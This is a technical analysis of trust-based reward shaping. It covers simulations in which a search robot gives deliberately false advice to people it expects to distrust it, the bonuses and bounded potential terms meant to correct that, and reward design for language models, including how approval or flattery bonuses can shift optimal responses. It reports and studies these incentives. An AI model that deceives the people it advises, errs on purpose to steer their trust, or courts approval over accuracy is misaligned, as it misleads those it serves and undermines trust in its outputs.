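The robot has to assume some behaviour model, and the person may not fit it. These are the results for an accurate robot and a starting trust of 0.33, using the figures from Guo and colleagues:

| Robot assumes | Person's behaviour | Task reward without bonus | Task reward with bonus | Final trust without bonus | Final trust with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
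| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −768 | −833 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Reverse psychology | Disuse | −809 | −763 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Disuse | Reverse psychology | −878 | −877 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Disuse | Disuse | −711 | −713 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The bonus helps most in the second row. The robot expects the person to do the opposite of what it recommends, so it gives false advice, which the person either follows or ignores. The bonus makes the robot more honest, which raises trust and improves the task reward by 46. When trust starts at 0.67, the bonus improves the task reward by 18 under the same mismatch, from −716 to −698.

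A more accurate sensor doesn't help a robot that has made this mistake. Without the bonus and with low starting trust, the total was −803 when the robot's scan was no more accurate than the rough estimate, and −809 when it was much more accurate. A better sensor also makes the robot's false advice more reliably wrong, which hurts a person who sometimes follows it.

Correcting the behaviour model helps more than adding the bonus. For a person who ignores advice they distrust, a robot that assumes disuse scores −711 without the bonus, which is 98 better than the robot that assumes reverse psychology. Adding the bonus to the first robot changes almost nothing, because it was already giving honest advice. Since the evidence on how people respond to machines favours disuse, a designer should question a reverse-psychology model before using a trust bonus to correct its effects.

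Assuming disuse doesn't guarantee that a robot will value trust, though. The robot in these simulations values trust because it treats its own scan as more accurate than the person's information. When Guo and colleagues had the robot treat the person's estimate as correct, low trust became more valuable than high trust.

### The bonus pays for correct advice

The bonus is meant to build trust, but it doesn't depend on how much the person trusts the robot. The robot gets the same amount for a success that raises trust from 0.33 to 0.38 as for one that raises it from 0.67 to 0.69. It gets nothing for an apology or a reassuring message, even if these would raise a real person's trust. This makes the bonus harder to exploit than a reward based on trust ratings, but the bonus builds trust only if real people respond to correct advice as the Beta model predicts.

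The advice most likely to prove correct is also not always the safest. In this task the two nearly coincide, because the gear becomes worthwhile at a danger of 0.47 and a threat becomes more likely than not at 0.5. Suppose instead that a threat reduced an unprotected person's health by 300 rather than 100. At a danger of 0.3, the expected loss would be 53.3 with the gear and 97.2 without it, so the robot should recommend the gear. Yet there is a 70% chance that the person will find no threat and count that advice as a failure. With trust of 0.6 under the reverse-psychology model, recommending the gear reduces the expected loss by about 8.8, but the first-site bonus favours the opposite advice by about 12.1, so on that one step the robot would advise against gear that the person should wear.

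Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) report a related problem in simulations in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. They paired a very cautious robot with an equally cautious person, and trust was still generally low. The robot planned around expected losses, but the person judged it by what they found at each site, where its caution often seemed unnecessary. A designer can reduce this problem by rewarding advice that was sensible given what the robot knew at the time, although the person may still lose trust when the gear turns out to be unnecessary.

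### Why the weight decays, and what happens at the end

Guo and colleagues reduce the bonus over time so that the robot builds trust at the start and then concentrates on the mission. This makes sense if early trust helps at many later sites. In the Beta model, early successes also change trust more than later ones. The undiscounted bonuses for 15 successes would add up to about 92, and the first three sites account for 72% of that total.

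The bonus is therefore small for most of the mission. If the site in the example came third, the bonus would favour honest advice by 12.84, just enough to outweigh the 12.81 gained from false advice. If it came fourth, the bonus would favour honest advice by only 8.4, and false advice would score higher in the one-step comparison. At site 15 the bonus is worth only 0.04 and there are no later sites where trust could matter, so the robot's plan again includes false advice for people who distrust it.

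The robot's plan also did not account for later missions with the same person. A constant weight would give the robot some incentive to be honest at every site, but it would also keep reducing the task reward. Another option is to reward the robot for the final trust level, so that it has a reason to protect trust at the end.

### No invariance guarantee

The bonus isn't potential-based. From totals of α = 50 and β = 100, one success and one failure lead to α = 60 and β = 120 in either order. The robot earns a bonus of 30.2 if the success comes first, but only 0.9 × 21.5 ≈ 19.4 if it comes second. A potential-based term would give the same discounted total for both orders, even if the potential changed from site to site.

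So the best policy for the task may no longer earn the most reward once the bonus is added, and in the low-trust missions it didn't. Guo and colleagues wanted this change because the best policy for the task was to give false advice. The drawback is that the formula doesn't limit how much task reward is lost. In the low-trust missions the loss was 65, about 8% of the original total, and the designer could only learn this by running the simulation. The team's 2023 design instead starts from a limit on the loss.

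### The size of the bonus

Guo and colleagues don't derive the 80 in the formula from anything in the task, yet the result depends heavily on it. With 38 in its place, the first-site bonus would be about 14.3, and false advice would score higher in the example's one-step comparison. Even 80 is too small when trust is low enough, so the bonus is least effective with the people who trust the robot least. At a trust of 0.1, for example, false advice saves 30.7 at this site, which is more than the 26.6 by which the bonus favours honesty.

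The number 80 is also meaningful only relative to the costs. If a designer multiplied every cost by ten and left the bonus alone, the bonus would have a tenth of its influence. In the task's own units, one correct piece of advice at the first site is worth about 30 points of the person's health, or 151 units of time. Someone who has to approve such a bonus can judge that exchange more easily than the number 80.

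### Later tests with people

The 2022 experiment by Bhat and colleagues, in which 45 people searched 100 houses with a drone's advice, comes closest to testing this bonus with humans. The drone earned a bonus for each success, weighted by w√(N − i) at house i of N, where w is a constant. This weight takes 75 houses to fall to about half its starting value, whereas λ(k) halves by the third site. Both formulas assume that trust matters more at the start, but they differ greatly in how much weight they give the bonus later on.

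Every participant worked with a drone that received the bonus. The experiment had no second group whose drone used the same model of people without the bonus, so it can't show whether the bonus raised trust or how much it reduced task reward. The participants' trust ratings test the dynamics model, not the reward.

Other experiments have tested robots that take trust into account but receive no reward for gaining it. Chen and colleagues and Zahedi and colleagues included trust in the state, and their robots built trust when this helped the task. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), a robot could try to collect objects by itself or ask its human supervisor for help. A policy that tracked the supervisor's trust led to better team performance than the best policy that ignored it. The estimates also suggested that asking for help with difficult objects can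 raise trust. These results show that a model of trust can be useful, but they aren't evidence for a trust bonus.

The Michigan group behind the 2022 drone experiment later dropped both the bonus and the reverse-psychology model. In the 2024 study by Bhat and colleagues, the reward covered only health and time. People who ignored the advice were assumed to favour whichever option looked better by their own priorities. Each of 24 students completed three missions of 40 sites, with a different version of the adviser each time. One version assumed that the person shared its priorities. Another learned the person's priorities from their choices but kept planning with its own. The third learned them and adopted them:

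| | Assumed shared priorities | Learned but kept its own | Learned and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last site | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Times the person agreed with the advice, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Trust was significantly higher with the third version, but team performance didn't differ significantly. People made similar choices in all three missions, apparently because the on-screen information was usually enough for them to decide without help. Bhat and colleagues suggest that trust rose because the third version agreed with people more often. If so, the adviser gained trust by recommending what people would have done anyway, with no sign that its advice was better.

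*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) extends this work, with 54 people in two experiments. Adapting to each individual raised trust only when the adviser started without a good estimate of people's typical priorities, and didn't appear to improve trust or performance when it had one. When the adviser lacked that estimate, much of the distrust came from a task reward R that didn't match what people cared about, and the adviser could reduce that distrust by correcting R, without adding the term F.

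## Setting a trust term by the task reward one will give up

In 2021, researchers chose the size of the trust bonus first, then used simulations to find how much it reduced the task reward. In Guo and colleagues' 2023 method, the designer first chooses the largest acceptable performance loss, ε, and then builds a trust term that cannot cause a larger loss. The task is still the search mission with protective gear, and the robot's state still contains the Beta model's two totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones.

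The new term is potential-based, but Guo and colleagues let the final potential depend on trust instead of setting it to zero, so the term can change the best policy. They limit how much the final potential can vary.

### Why the loss stays within the limit

Let J(π) be the expected task return of a policy π over a mission of N sites, and let P(π) be the expected potential after the last site. The shaping rewards cancel as usual, apart from the first and last potentials:

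shaped return of π = J(π) + γᴺP(π) − Φ(start)

Call the best policy for the task π* and the best policy for the shaped reward π′. Writing this equation for each policy and subtracting gives

J(π*) − J(π′) = [shaped return of π* − shaped return of π′] + γᴺ[P(π′) − P(π*)]

The left side is the performance loss. The first bracket cannot be positive, because no policy has a higher shaped return than π′. Therefore

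performance loss ≤ γᴺ[P(π′) − P(π*)]

The loss stays within ε if the two expected final potentials differ by at most γ⁻ᴺε. The designer doesn't know either policy in advance, so Guo and colleagues also give a stricter condition that is easier to check. It requires the highest and lowest possible final potentials to differ by at most γ⁻ᴺε.

If every final state has the same potential, the right side is zero and adding the term loses no task reward. This is the safe case that Grześ identified. Because the loss cannot be negative, the inequality also implies that P(π′) is at least P(π*), so adding the term never lowers the expected final potential.

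Most of this argument would work for any added reward, because the loss is at most how much more π′ collects from the added term than π* does. The loss from the 2021 bonus was therefore limited too, although its designers didn't derive the limit. The bonus totals at most about 77 over 15 sites after discounting, so it cannot reduce the discounted task return by more than that. The advantage of a potential is that the designer only has to examine the states in which the mission can end.

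### A payment at the end of the mission

Every policy loses the same Φ(start), so the robot chooses as though it received the task reward during the mission and then a single reward of Φ after the last site. If Φ increases with trust, that last reward is for final trust, and the robot will give up task return whenever doing so raises the expected final Φ by more than the task return it loses.

The term therefore changes the goal, even though it has the form designers normally use to avoid changing it. If a programmer "corrected" the code by setting the final potential to zero, the robot would lose its incentive to earn trust and go back to giving false advice to people who distrust it.

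### Finding the largest term that fits

Guo and colleagues use a linear potential, Φ = aα + bβ, and have to choose a and b. Each success adds wˢ to α and each failure adds wᶠ to β. If K of the N recommendations are correct, the final potential is

a(α₁ + wˢK) + b(β₁ + wᶠ(N − K))

where α₁ and β₁ are the starting totals. Each extra success changes this by awˢ − bwᶠ. As K can be anything from 0 to N, the highest and lowest final potentials differ by N times the size of that amount.

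To encourage the robot to build trust, the shaping reward should be much higher after a success than after a failure. The difference is γ(awˢ − bwᶠ), so the designer has to solve this problem:

maximise awˢ − bwᶠ, subject to −γ⁻ᴺε/N ≤ awˢ − bwᶠ ≤ γ⁻ᴺε/N

This is a *linear program*, which means that both the quantity to maximise and the limits on it are linear in a and b. Here the solution is simple because the same expression appears in both places, so the best choice is to set it equal to its upper limit. Many pairs of a and b do this. Guo and colleagues pick the one with b = 0, which gives

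Φ = cα, with c = γ⁻ᴺε / (Nwˢ)

### Paying for trust is paying for accuracy

Substituting this potential into the formula for the total shaping return gives

γᴺc(α₁ + wˢK) − cα₁ = ε × K/N − c(1 − γᴺ)α₁

The last part is fixed before the mission starts. The rest is ε times the share of recommendations that prove correct, so in this model rewarding the robot for trust is the same as rewarding it for accuracy.

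The trust reward doesn't depend on wˢ, which cancels out, or on wᶠ, which never appears in it. The robot therefore receives the same trust reward for a correct recommendation to a disbeliever, whose trust hardly rises after a success, as to someone whose trust rises quickly. It still uses the weights to predict what each person will do.

Other potentials based on α and β give a similar result, because the final totals in this model depend only on K. However, the trust reward may rise unevenly with K. Suppose the potential is proportional to the trust level α/(α + β), with starting totals of α = 50 and β = 100 and weights of 10 and 20. Final trust is then 0.11 with no correct recommendations, 0.35 with 8 and 0.67 with 15, so the last seven correct recommendations add more reward than the first eight.

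The designer could therefore leave trust out of the reward and reward correct recommendations instead. With γ = 1, the trust term is a flat bonus of ε/N for each correct recommendation. With a smaller γ, a bonus of (ε/N)/γᵏ⁻¹ for a correct recommendation at site k ranks the policies as the trust term does. Like the 2021 bonus, the term is hard to exploit but builds trust only if the Beta model is right.

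The equivalence also gives a tighter limit on the loss:

performance loss ≤ (ε/N) × the increase in the expected number of correct recommendations

The robot will therefore give up at most ε/N of task reward, on average, for each additional correct recommendation. It can lose the full ε only if its recommendations go from always wrong to always right. In this mission, the most accurate advice is right 75% of the time on average and the least accurate 25%, so the share of correct recommendations can rise by at most 50 percentage points and the loss cannot exceed ε/2.

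### How large ε has to be

The 2023 paper uses γ = 0.9 but doesn't give the number of sites or the weight of a success in its simulations. For illustration, the figures below use N = 15 and wˢ = 10 from the 2021 mission. They apply to the earlier example, in which the first site has a danger of 0.06 and honest advice is 88 percentage points more likely to be right than false advice.

| | ε = 30 | ε = 300 |
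|---|---|---|
| Multiplier c | 0.97 | 9.71 |
| Value of one correct recommendation at the start of the mission | 2 | 20 |
| Advantage of honest advice from the trust term | 1.76 | 17.6 |
| Task reward gained by false advice at trust of 1/3 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Trust above which honest advice wins | 0.48 | 0.27 |

The 12.8 is the earlier figure for a reverse-psychology partner. With ε = 30, false advice still scores higher in this one-step comparison, and honest advice would score higher only if ε were above about 218.

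A designer needs to know the mission's total cost to judge those numbers. In the 2021 simulations, the total was roughly 770 when trust started low, or about 400 after discounting if the cost is spread evenly. An ε of 30 is then about 7% of the discounted cost, and an ε of 300 is about three-quarters. A designer who sets a modest limit may therefore get a term that is too weak to stop the false advice. One remedy is to use the tighter bound, which lets a designer willing to lose 30 set ε to 60 in this mission. The designer can raise ε further if a simulation shows that the real loss is still below 30.

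Even so, ε is easier to discuss than the 80 in the 2021 formula, because it is measured in the units of the task.

The limit applies to discounted return, and the discounting matters more in longer missions. With γ = 0.9, a loss at site 15 counts for only 23% as much as the same loss at site 1. The trust reward comes at the end, so when the robot reaches the last site, one correct recommendation is worth 8.7 with ε = 30 and 87 with ε = 300. The 2021 bonus, by contrast, is worth almost nothing by then. With ε = 300, the robot gives honest advice at the last site at this level of danger, however little its partner trusts it. With ε = 30, it still gives false advice if trust is 1/3, because honesty is worth only 7.7 there.

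In a mission of 100 sites with ε = 30, a correct recommendation at the last site would be worth about 10,000 when the robot reaches it, while the possible task costs at a site range only from 6 to 110. The bound would still hold, since at the start of the mission the robot discounts that site almost to nothing, but at the last few sites the robot would ignore people's health and time. If every site matters equally, the designer should set γ to 1, which is possible because the mission has a fixed length. Each correct recommendation is then worth ε/N.

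Like the 2021 bonus, the trust term can favour advice that is more likely to prove correct but less safe. In the earlier example of a more harmful threat, recommending the gear reduces the expected loss by about 8.8. With ε = 300, the trust term favours advising against it by 8.0 at the first site and 8.9 at the second. In a one-step comparison, the robot would therefore advise against the gear from the second site onwards.

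### What the simulations found

Guo and colleagues calculated the robot's best policy for four values of ε and a range of starting totals. In every case, the danger at the first site was 0.06 and the simulated partner followed the reverse-psychology model.

With ε = 0, the robot's first recommendation changed from honest to false at roughly α₁ = β₁, where trust is 0.5. The first recommendation was honest from more of the starting points with ε = 30, and from most of them with ε = 300. This agrees with the one-step comparison, where the trust needed for honesty falls as ε rises. The loss of task reward stayed within ε in every case, as proved.

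These results show that the term changes the robot's advice in the intended direction, but they don't include figures for final trust. They also cover only the behaviour model in which false advice is most useful. A robot that assumed disuse already gave honest advice in the 2021 simulations, so the term would probably have little effect on it.

Guo and colleagues also found that as ε rises, starting points with low trust get higher shaped returns than those with high trust. They suggest this happens because the shaping reward becomes large enough to dominate the total, and low-trust states appear to offer more opportunity to earn it.

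Only the first reason fits the algebra, because a correct recommendation earns ε/N from every starting point. The pattern comes from the fixed deduction c(1 − γᴺ)α₁. With ε = 300 and the illustrative values, the deduction is 386 for a partner with α₁ = 50 and 771 for one with α₁ = 100. The difference of 386 is more than the 300 a robot could earn by getting all 15 recommendations right. A robot with a distrustful partner therefore starts with a smaller deduction but has no better chance of earning the reward.

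No policy can change this penalty, so it doesn't affect the robot's advice. But it can mislead someone who uses the shaped return to decide which partners the robot works best with. Using the task return, or adding the penalty back to the shaped return, avoids this problem. The penalty is zero when γ = 1.

### When a success earns a negative reward

The first rule that Guo and colleagues propose is that the shaping reward should be zero or more whenever trust rises, and negative otherwise. The linear potential doesn't always obey it. With the illustrative values, the rewards are

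after a success: c(9 − 0.1α)

after a failure: −0.1cα

When α is above 90, even a success earns a negative amount. With α = 100 and ε = 30, a success earns −0.97 and a failure earns −9.71. This happens because discounting outweighs a small improvement, an effect that Müller and Kudenko describe for positive potentials in general.

The negative sign doesn't make the robot avoid successes, because the deduction of 0.1cα is the same whatever the robot recommends at that site, and a success earns 8.74 more than a failure. At the first site, a success raises α for the rest of the mission, which increases later deductions by a discounted total of 6.74. That leaves a gain of 2, the value of a correct recommendation in the table above.

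The sign could still matter to a robot that learns by trial and error, because its starting estimates determine whether a reward of −0.97 looks good or bad. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the best policy directly from the model.

One potential that satisfies the rule grows by a factor of 1/γ with every success and stays the same after a failure. A success then earns exactly zero, and a failure always brings a penalty. This would change the incentives, because the first mistake of the mission would bring the largest penalty and each later one a smaller penalty. With ε = 30, the penalty would fall from 3.8 for the first mistake to 0.9 for the fifteenth.

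### Aiming at a chosen level of trust

More trust isn't always better, so Guo and colleagues also suggest a version that aims at a target level t*. The shaping reward should be zero or more when trust moves closer to the target, and negative when it moves away. They don't test this version or give a potential function for it.

An obvious choice is minus the distance to the target, Φ = −|t − t*|. Suppose the distance grows from 0.20 to 0.21. With γ = 0.9, the shaping reward is

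0.9 × (−0.21) + 0.20 = +0.011

so the robot earns a positive reward for moving trust in the wrong direction. From a distance of 0.20, it does so for any move that ends less than about 0.222 from the target. Müller and Kudenko show that negative potentials generally reward small declines in this way, and that a continuous potential cannot give the right sign to every small change in both directions.

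As before, the sign matters less than how the outcomes compare. Moving closer, to a distance of 0.19, would give +0.029, so the robot still does better by moving towards the target. The reward at the end is also highest when trust finishes on target.

A more serious problem is that the robot may have to give bad advice to reach the target. Suppose a partner starts with α = 100 and β = 50, so trust is 0.667, and the designer sets t* to the same value. With weights of 10 and 20, trust finishes on target if the robot is right at 12 of the 15 sites. If it is right at all 15, trust rises to 0.833 and the robot receives less reward. With ε = 30 and the potential scaled to fit the limit, three deliberate mistakes would be worth 11.25 to the robot at the start of the mission. Only mistakes lower trust in the Beta model, so the robot would have to make them on purpose, much as the robot arm in the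 simulation by Chen and colleagues dropped bottles to make its partner more careful.

Setting the target to the robot's reliability doesn't calibrate trust either. A robot that is right at 12 of 15 sites is 80% reliable, but this partner's trust in it ends at 0.667. To bring trust up to 0.8, the robot would have to be right at more than 14 sites, and its reliability would then exceed the 0.8 target. To calibrate trust without changing its accuracy, the robot needs another action, such as telling the person how confident it is, and a trust model that includes the effect of that action.

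### One limit or the full set of trade-offs

A designer could calculate all the best trade-offs between task return and trust and then pick one, instead of choosing ε in advance. A policy belongs to this set, called the *Pareto front*, if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. Guo and colleagues decided against this approach because it can require a lot of computation and choosing from the front takes expert knowledge.

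Their own method in effect finds one point on a front. The robot maximises the task return plus ε/N times the expected number of correct recommendations, which is a weighted sum of two objectives. A weighted sum can miss useful options, as this invented example shows:

| Policy | Expected correct recommendations out of 15 | Performance loss |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 0 |
| Y | 7 | 24 |
| Z | 10 | 30 |

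If a correct recommendation is worth less than 5, which happens when ε is below 75, the robot chooses X. If it is worth more, the robot chooses Z. The robot never chooses Y, although neither X nor Z beats Y on both objectives. A designer who is willing to give up 25 in task reward and sets ε to 25 therefore gets X and no improvement in trust, even though Y would have improved trust within that limit.

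Weighted sums can find only the solutions in convex parts of the Pareto front, which *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) describes as a basic limitation. To approximate the front, researchers usually train many times with different weights.

Choosing at random between policies adds options. If the robot picks Z with a probability of 5/6 and X otherwise, the average loss is 25 and the average number of correct recommendations is 9, which is better than Y. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) points out that solving one weighted problem for each preference finds only the deterministic policies on the front, so it misses mixtures like this one. The paper's algorithm uses the geometry of the front to find all of it. *Divide and Conquer*, by Röpke, Reymond and colleagues,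 also presents a method with guarantees for recovering the front. However, a mixture may be hard to defend to the people involved, because one partner in six would get a robot that is usually wrong.

The two objections to calculating the front are weak for this mission. Before each site, the two trust totals depend only on how many successes the robot has had, so 15 sites give 120 combinations of site and trust. Solving the problem for fifty different weights would take little computation. Choosing ε also takes judgement, and a designer who has seen the front can choose knowing how many correct recommendations each concession gains. A limit that holds without calculation is more valuable for tasks too large to solve repeatedly.

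### When the person adapts too

Guo and colleagues describe the mission as a two-player game but assume that the person follows a fixed rule. This makes the person part of the robot's environment, and the bound compares two robot policies under the same human rule. A real partner may change that rule. For example, someone who notices that the robot has become honest may stop doing the opposite of what it recommends.

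In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) study shaping in games where every player can adapt. They prove that potential-based terms preserve the Nash equilibria even when each player has a different potential, and that any other kind of term changes the equilibria in at least one game. Their result requires the potential to be zero in final states, so it doesn't cover a trust term that rewards the agent for the final state.

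The earlier algebra gives a weaker guarantee for such a term. If the final potentials stay within the limit, the robot could gain at most ε in task return at any equilibrium of the shaped game by changing only its own policy. But this doesn't limit how much worse that equilibrium is than another the pair might have reached.

An experiment in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) shows why that matters. It used the coordination game described earlier, but with a reward of 9 for the safe option. Without shaping, the agents settled on the same action and earned the full 10 in 72% of cases. A helpful potential raised this to 100%, while a misleading one lowered it to 0% because the agents settled on the safe option. A bonus that wasn't potential-based made them settle on different actions and earn −10.

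The misleading potential reduced the agents' reward by only one point, but the loss could be larger in a game with a larger gap between its equilibria. Shaping only one player can change the outcome, because it changes what the other player experiences. Devlin and Kudenko cite a study in which a shaped agent led an unshaped one to a joint policy with a higher average reward. A robot with a trust term and a partner without one are a similar pair, so a designer who expects the partner to learn should test the two together and not rely on ε.

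### Keeping the two objectives separate

A designer can also keep the task reward and the trust reward as two separate numbers and use potentials only to speed up learning. Mannion and colleagues prove that if each objective has its own potential, the usual cancellation applies to each, so the Pareto front stays the same. In their experiments, shaping helped a single agent learn faster without changing the set of best trade-offs it found. With several agents, shaping could change which trade-offs they learned, as in the coordination game.

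For the search robot, the designer would set both learning potentials to zero at the end of the mission and use a separate reward for accuracy or trust. The designer can then adjust the potentials freely during training, because only changing the weight on the trust reward changes how much task return the robot will give up.

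## Adding people's approval to the training of language models

The designer of a search robot can assign numerical values to health and time, so they can calculate how much adding a trust term reduces the task reward. Developers of language models can make this calculation only when they can check an answer, as with arithmetic or code. They therefore combine several scores, some of which depend on whether people like the response.

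### What goes into the reward

A language model writes a response one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the run ends when the model produces an end marker. The model usually receives a reward only at the end. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) explains that the model therefore gets almost no feedback on the earlier tokens.

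The Chinese company DeepSeek published its formula in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on training a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The first four rows of this table come from that formula, and the others are common additions:

| Part of the reward | What earns it | Is it an attitude term? |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness check | A right answer in maths, or code that passes its tests | No, this is the task reward |
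| Format | Reasoning placed between the required tags | No, it affects what readers and software receive |
| Language consistency | Reasoning in a single language | No, it affects how easy the text is to read |
| Reward-model score | A response that a rater would probably prefer or call safe | Partly |
| Length penalty | Fewer tokens | No, it affects reading time and cost |
| Users' ratings | A thumbs-up from the person who received the response | Yes |
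| Simulated emotion | An improvement in the mood of a simulated user | Yes, for an imaginary person |

The reward-model score is the ambiguous case, because developers treat approval as evidence that a response is good. The approval can also come from a language model instead of people. To train its helpfulness model, DeepSeek had another language model compare 66,000 pairs of responses. It asked for each judgement four times with the order shuffled, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model wouldn't simply favour long ones.

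Developers also subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from a *reference model*, usually a copy saved before this stage of training. The penalty is a coefficient β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It keeps the model from producing strange text that happens to score well, but it also determines how much a small bonus can change the model's responses. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) gives the standard objective as the expected reward minus this penalty. The best policy for that objective multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(d/β) when their rewards differ by d. With Chu's β of 0.004, a bonus of 0.01 for the friendlier of two equally good responses would eventually multiply its odds by about 12, compared with only 1.1 if β were 0.1.

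DeepSeek turns rewards into training signals with a method called *GRPO*. For each question, the model writes 16 responses. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets the resulting number, which measures how the response compares with the others in the group but not which tokens made it better or worse.

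### Why the old guarantee rarely carries over

Training on preferences alone leaves no separate task reward to preserve. A maths problem does have one, but there the difficulty is that each response gets only one score. Over a response of T tokens, the potentials cancel as usual to leave

γᵀΦ(finished response) − Φ(prompt)

Only the first part can vary between responses to the same prompt. If it does, it acts as a bonus on the finished response and can change which response is best.

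The usual fix is to set the final potential to zero. *HarnessMDP* (2026), a paper on training a controller for the software around a language model, proves that the shaped objective then differs from the task objective only by a constant. But GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes any constant, so a term that satisfies the theorem has no effect on training. In its experiments, *HarnessMDP* sets every potential to zero and rewards only the quality of the final result.

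If the final potential can take any value, the label "potential-based" means very little. A developer could set the potential to zero for all unfinished text and to any bonus divided by γᵀ for the finished response. A reward for flattery would fit this form. Wang and colleagues, who studied rewards written by language models, note that an agent can't collect a one-time bonus repeatedly, but that the bonus can still change which run is best.

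### Two claims of invariance

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, reward a model for well-organised reasoning as well as correct answers. Their reward is

r = v × (1 − α + αq)

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the reasoning, and α is 0.2. A wrong answer earns nothing and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1. The quality score comes from a reward model trained on 103,000 pairs of reasoning traces. All of these traces led to correct answers, so the score should reflect the reasoning rather than the result.

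They state that this reward has exactly the same best policies as v alone. Two correct responses with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.3 provide a counterexample. Both earn 1 under v, so a model that always writes the second response is optimal. Under r, the responses earn 0.98 and 0.86, so the same model is not optimal.

The error is in the final potential. In the proof, the potential of a partial response is its quality score if the answer turns out to be correct, and the shaping terms add up to γᵀ times the score of the finished response. The theorem requires this sum to be zero, but making it zero would remove the reward for good reasoning. The proof repeats the 1999 Bellman equation argument without adjusting it for runs that end. The potential also depends on whether the answer will be correct, which the partial response may not determine.

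If a model can learn to answer every question correctly, the best policy for r also does so, because any correct answer earns more than any wrong one. A model with limited capacity, however, may face a trade-off between accuracy and quality. Suppose it could end up answering 90% of questions correctly with a quality score of 0.3, or 80% with a score of 0.9. The average rewards are 0.774 and 0.784, so the less accurate model earns more. Since every correct answer earns at least 0.8, the best policy for r must still reach at least 80% of the highest possible accuracy. α therefore limits the performance loss, as ε does for the search robot.

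Although the proof doesn't hold, adding the term improved accuracy in the experiments. Compared with training on correctness alone, the combined reward raised one 7-billion-parameter model's average from 27.9% to 31.1% on five science and general reasoning tests, and from 44.0% to 46.0% on five maths tests. Two other models also improved.

Chu makes a similar claim for a reward that adds a learned score for the whole response, weighted by 0.3, to a reward model's score. Chu correctly states that the added terms reduce to the first and last states, but then concludes that the result doesn't depend on the policy, even though the last state is the finished response, which the policy writes. The finished responses also can't all have a potential of zero, because the learned score has to be higher for preferred responses than for rejected ones.

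With GRPO, adding the learned score raised the model's win rate from 84.3% to 90.8% on AlpacaEval, where another language model judges the responses. Since GRPO cancels any constant, the gain must come from the part of the score that changes the goal. Besides preference, Chu measured accuracy on a maths test, which rose from 44.5% to 53.4%. A language-model judge also gave higher marks for honesty and safety, although these marks are still a form of approval.

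### Shaping each token by predicted length

A potential-based term can keep its guarantee and still affect training if the learning algorithm uses a separate reward for each token. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, describe such a term. They train a model to predict, from the text so far, how much of the response is left. If n tokens remain, the value it should predict is

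Φ = −(1 − γⁿ)

This is close to −1 when a long way remains and close to 0 near the end. It is set to exactly 0 at the end marker.

With γ = 0.9, chosen here to keep the numbers simple, a state with 10 tokens left has a potential of −0.65. The shaping reward for the next token depends on how it changes the prediction:

| Predicted tokens left after the next token | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| 5 | +0.28 |
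| 9 | +0.10 |
| 20 | −0.14 |

A token that brings the end closer gets a higher reward immediately, but the discounted total of these rewards is −Φ(prompt) for responses of any length. The model therefore gets feedback on each token without any overall reason to prefer short responses.

A direct length penalty can give a model a reason to trade accuracy for shorter responses. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0005 per token. A model that is right 90% of the time with 1,000 tokens averages 0.40, while one that is right 70% of the time with 500 tokens averages 0.45. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also report results for ART, a model that other researchers had trained with a length penalty. On a set of competition maths problems, ART averaged 5,599 tokens per response and 51% accuracy, compared with 6,595 tokens and 60% for the original model. A developer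 may accept lower accuracy to save time and money, but that is a different goal.

They used their predictor to control length while a model generated text but did not train a model with the shaping term, so it isn't known whether the term speeds up learning. They recommend freezing the predictor during training, since it estimates length for one particular policy.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) presents another token-level method, which spreads the reward model's score over the tokens of the response. If the shares add up to the original score and there is no discounting, every response keeps its total reward, so the ranking of responses and the best policy stay the same. Any bias toward flattery in the reward model therefore still affects which policy is best.

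### A reward for staying in one language

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero using only correctness and format. It learned to solve hard problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. When training R1, the company added this term:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

DeepSeek added a term to the reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. If 50 words out of 500 are in another language, the term is worth 0.9. It counted at full weight, whether or not the answer was correct. In a comparison, performance was slightly lower with the term than without it, which DeepSeek accepted in exchange for more readable reasoning.

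Readers may well prefer the result, but the term is based on counting words, not on readers' opinions. The model therefore can't increase it by flattering anyone, but a muddled paragraph still gets the full amount if it is all in one language. DeepSeek also made R1's reasoning easier to read by removing mixed-language reasoning from the examples it used in a later stage of training.

The benefit is mostly limited to two languages. DeepSeek warns that R1 may reason and reply in English when a question is in neither English nor Chinese. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that R1 still mixed languages, and that restricting reasoning to Latin or Chinese script significantly improved performance on questions in languages such as Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. A reward for reasoning in the user's own language might therefore reduce accuracy for those users more than DeepSeek's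 comparison suggests. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a small model that had learned from R1's outputs. The model stayed consistent in English and Chinese but not in several of the other six languages.

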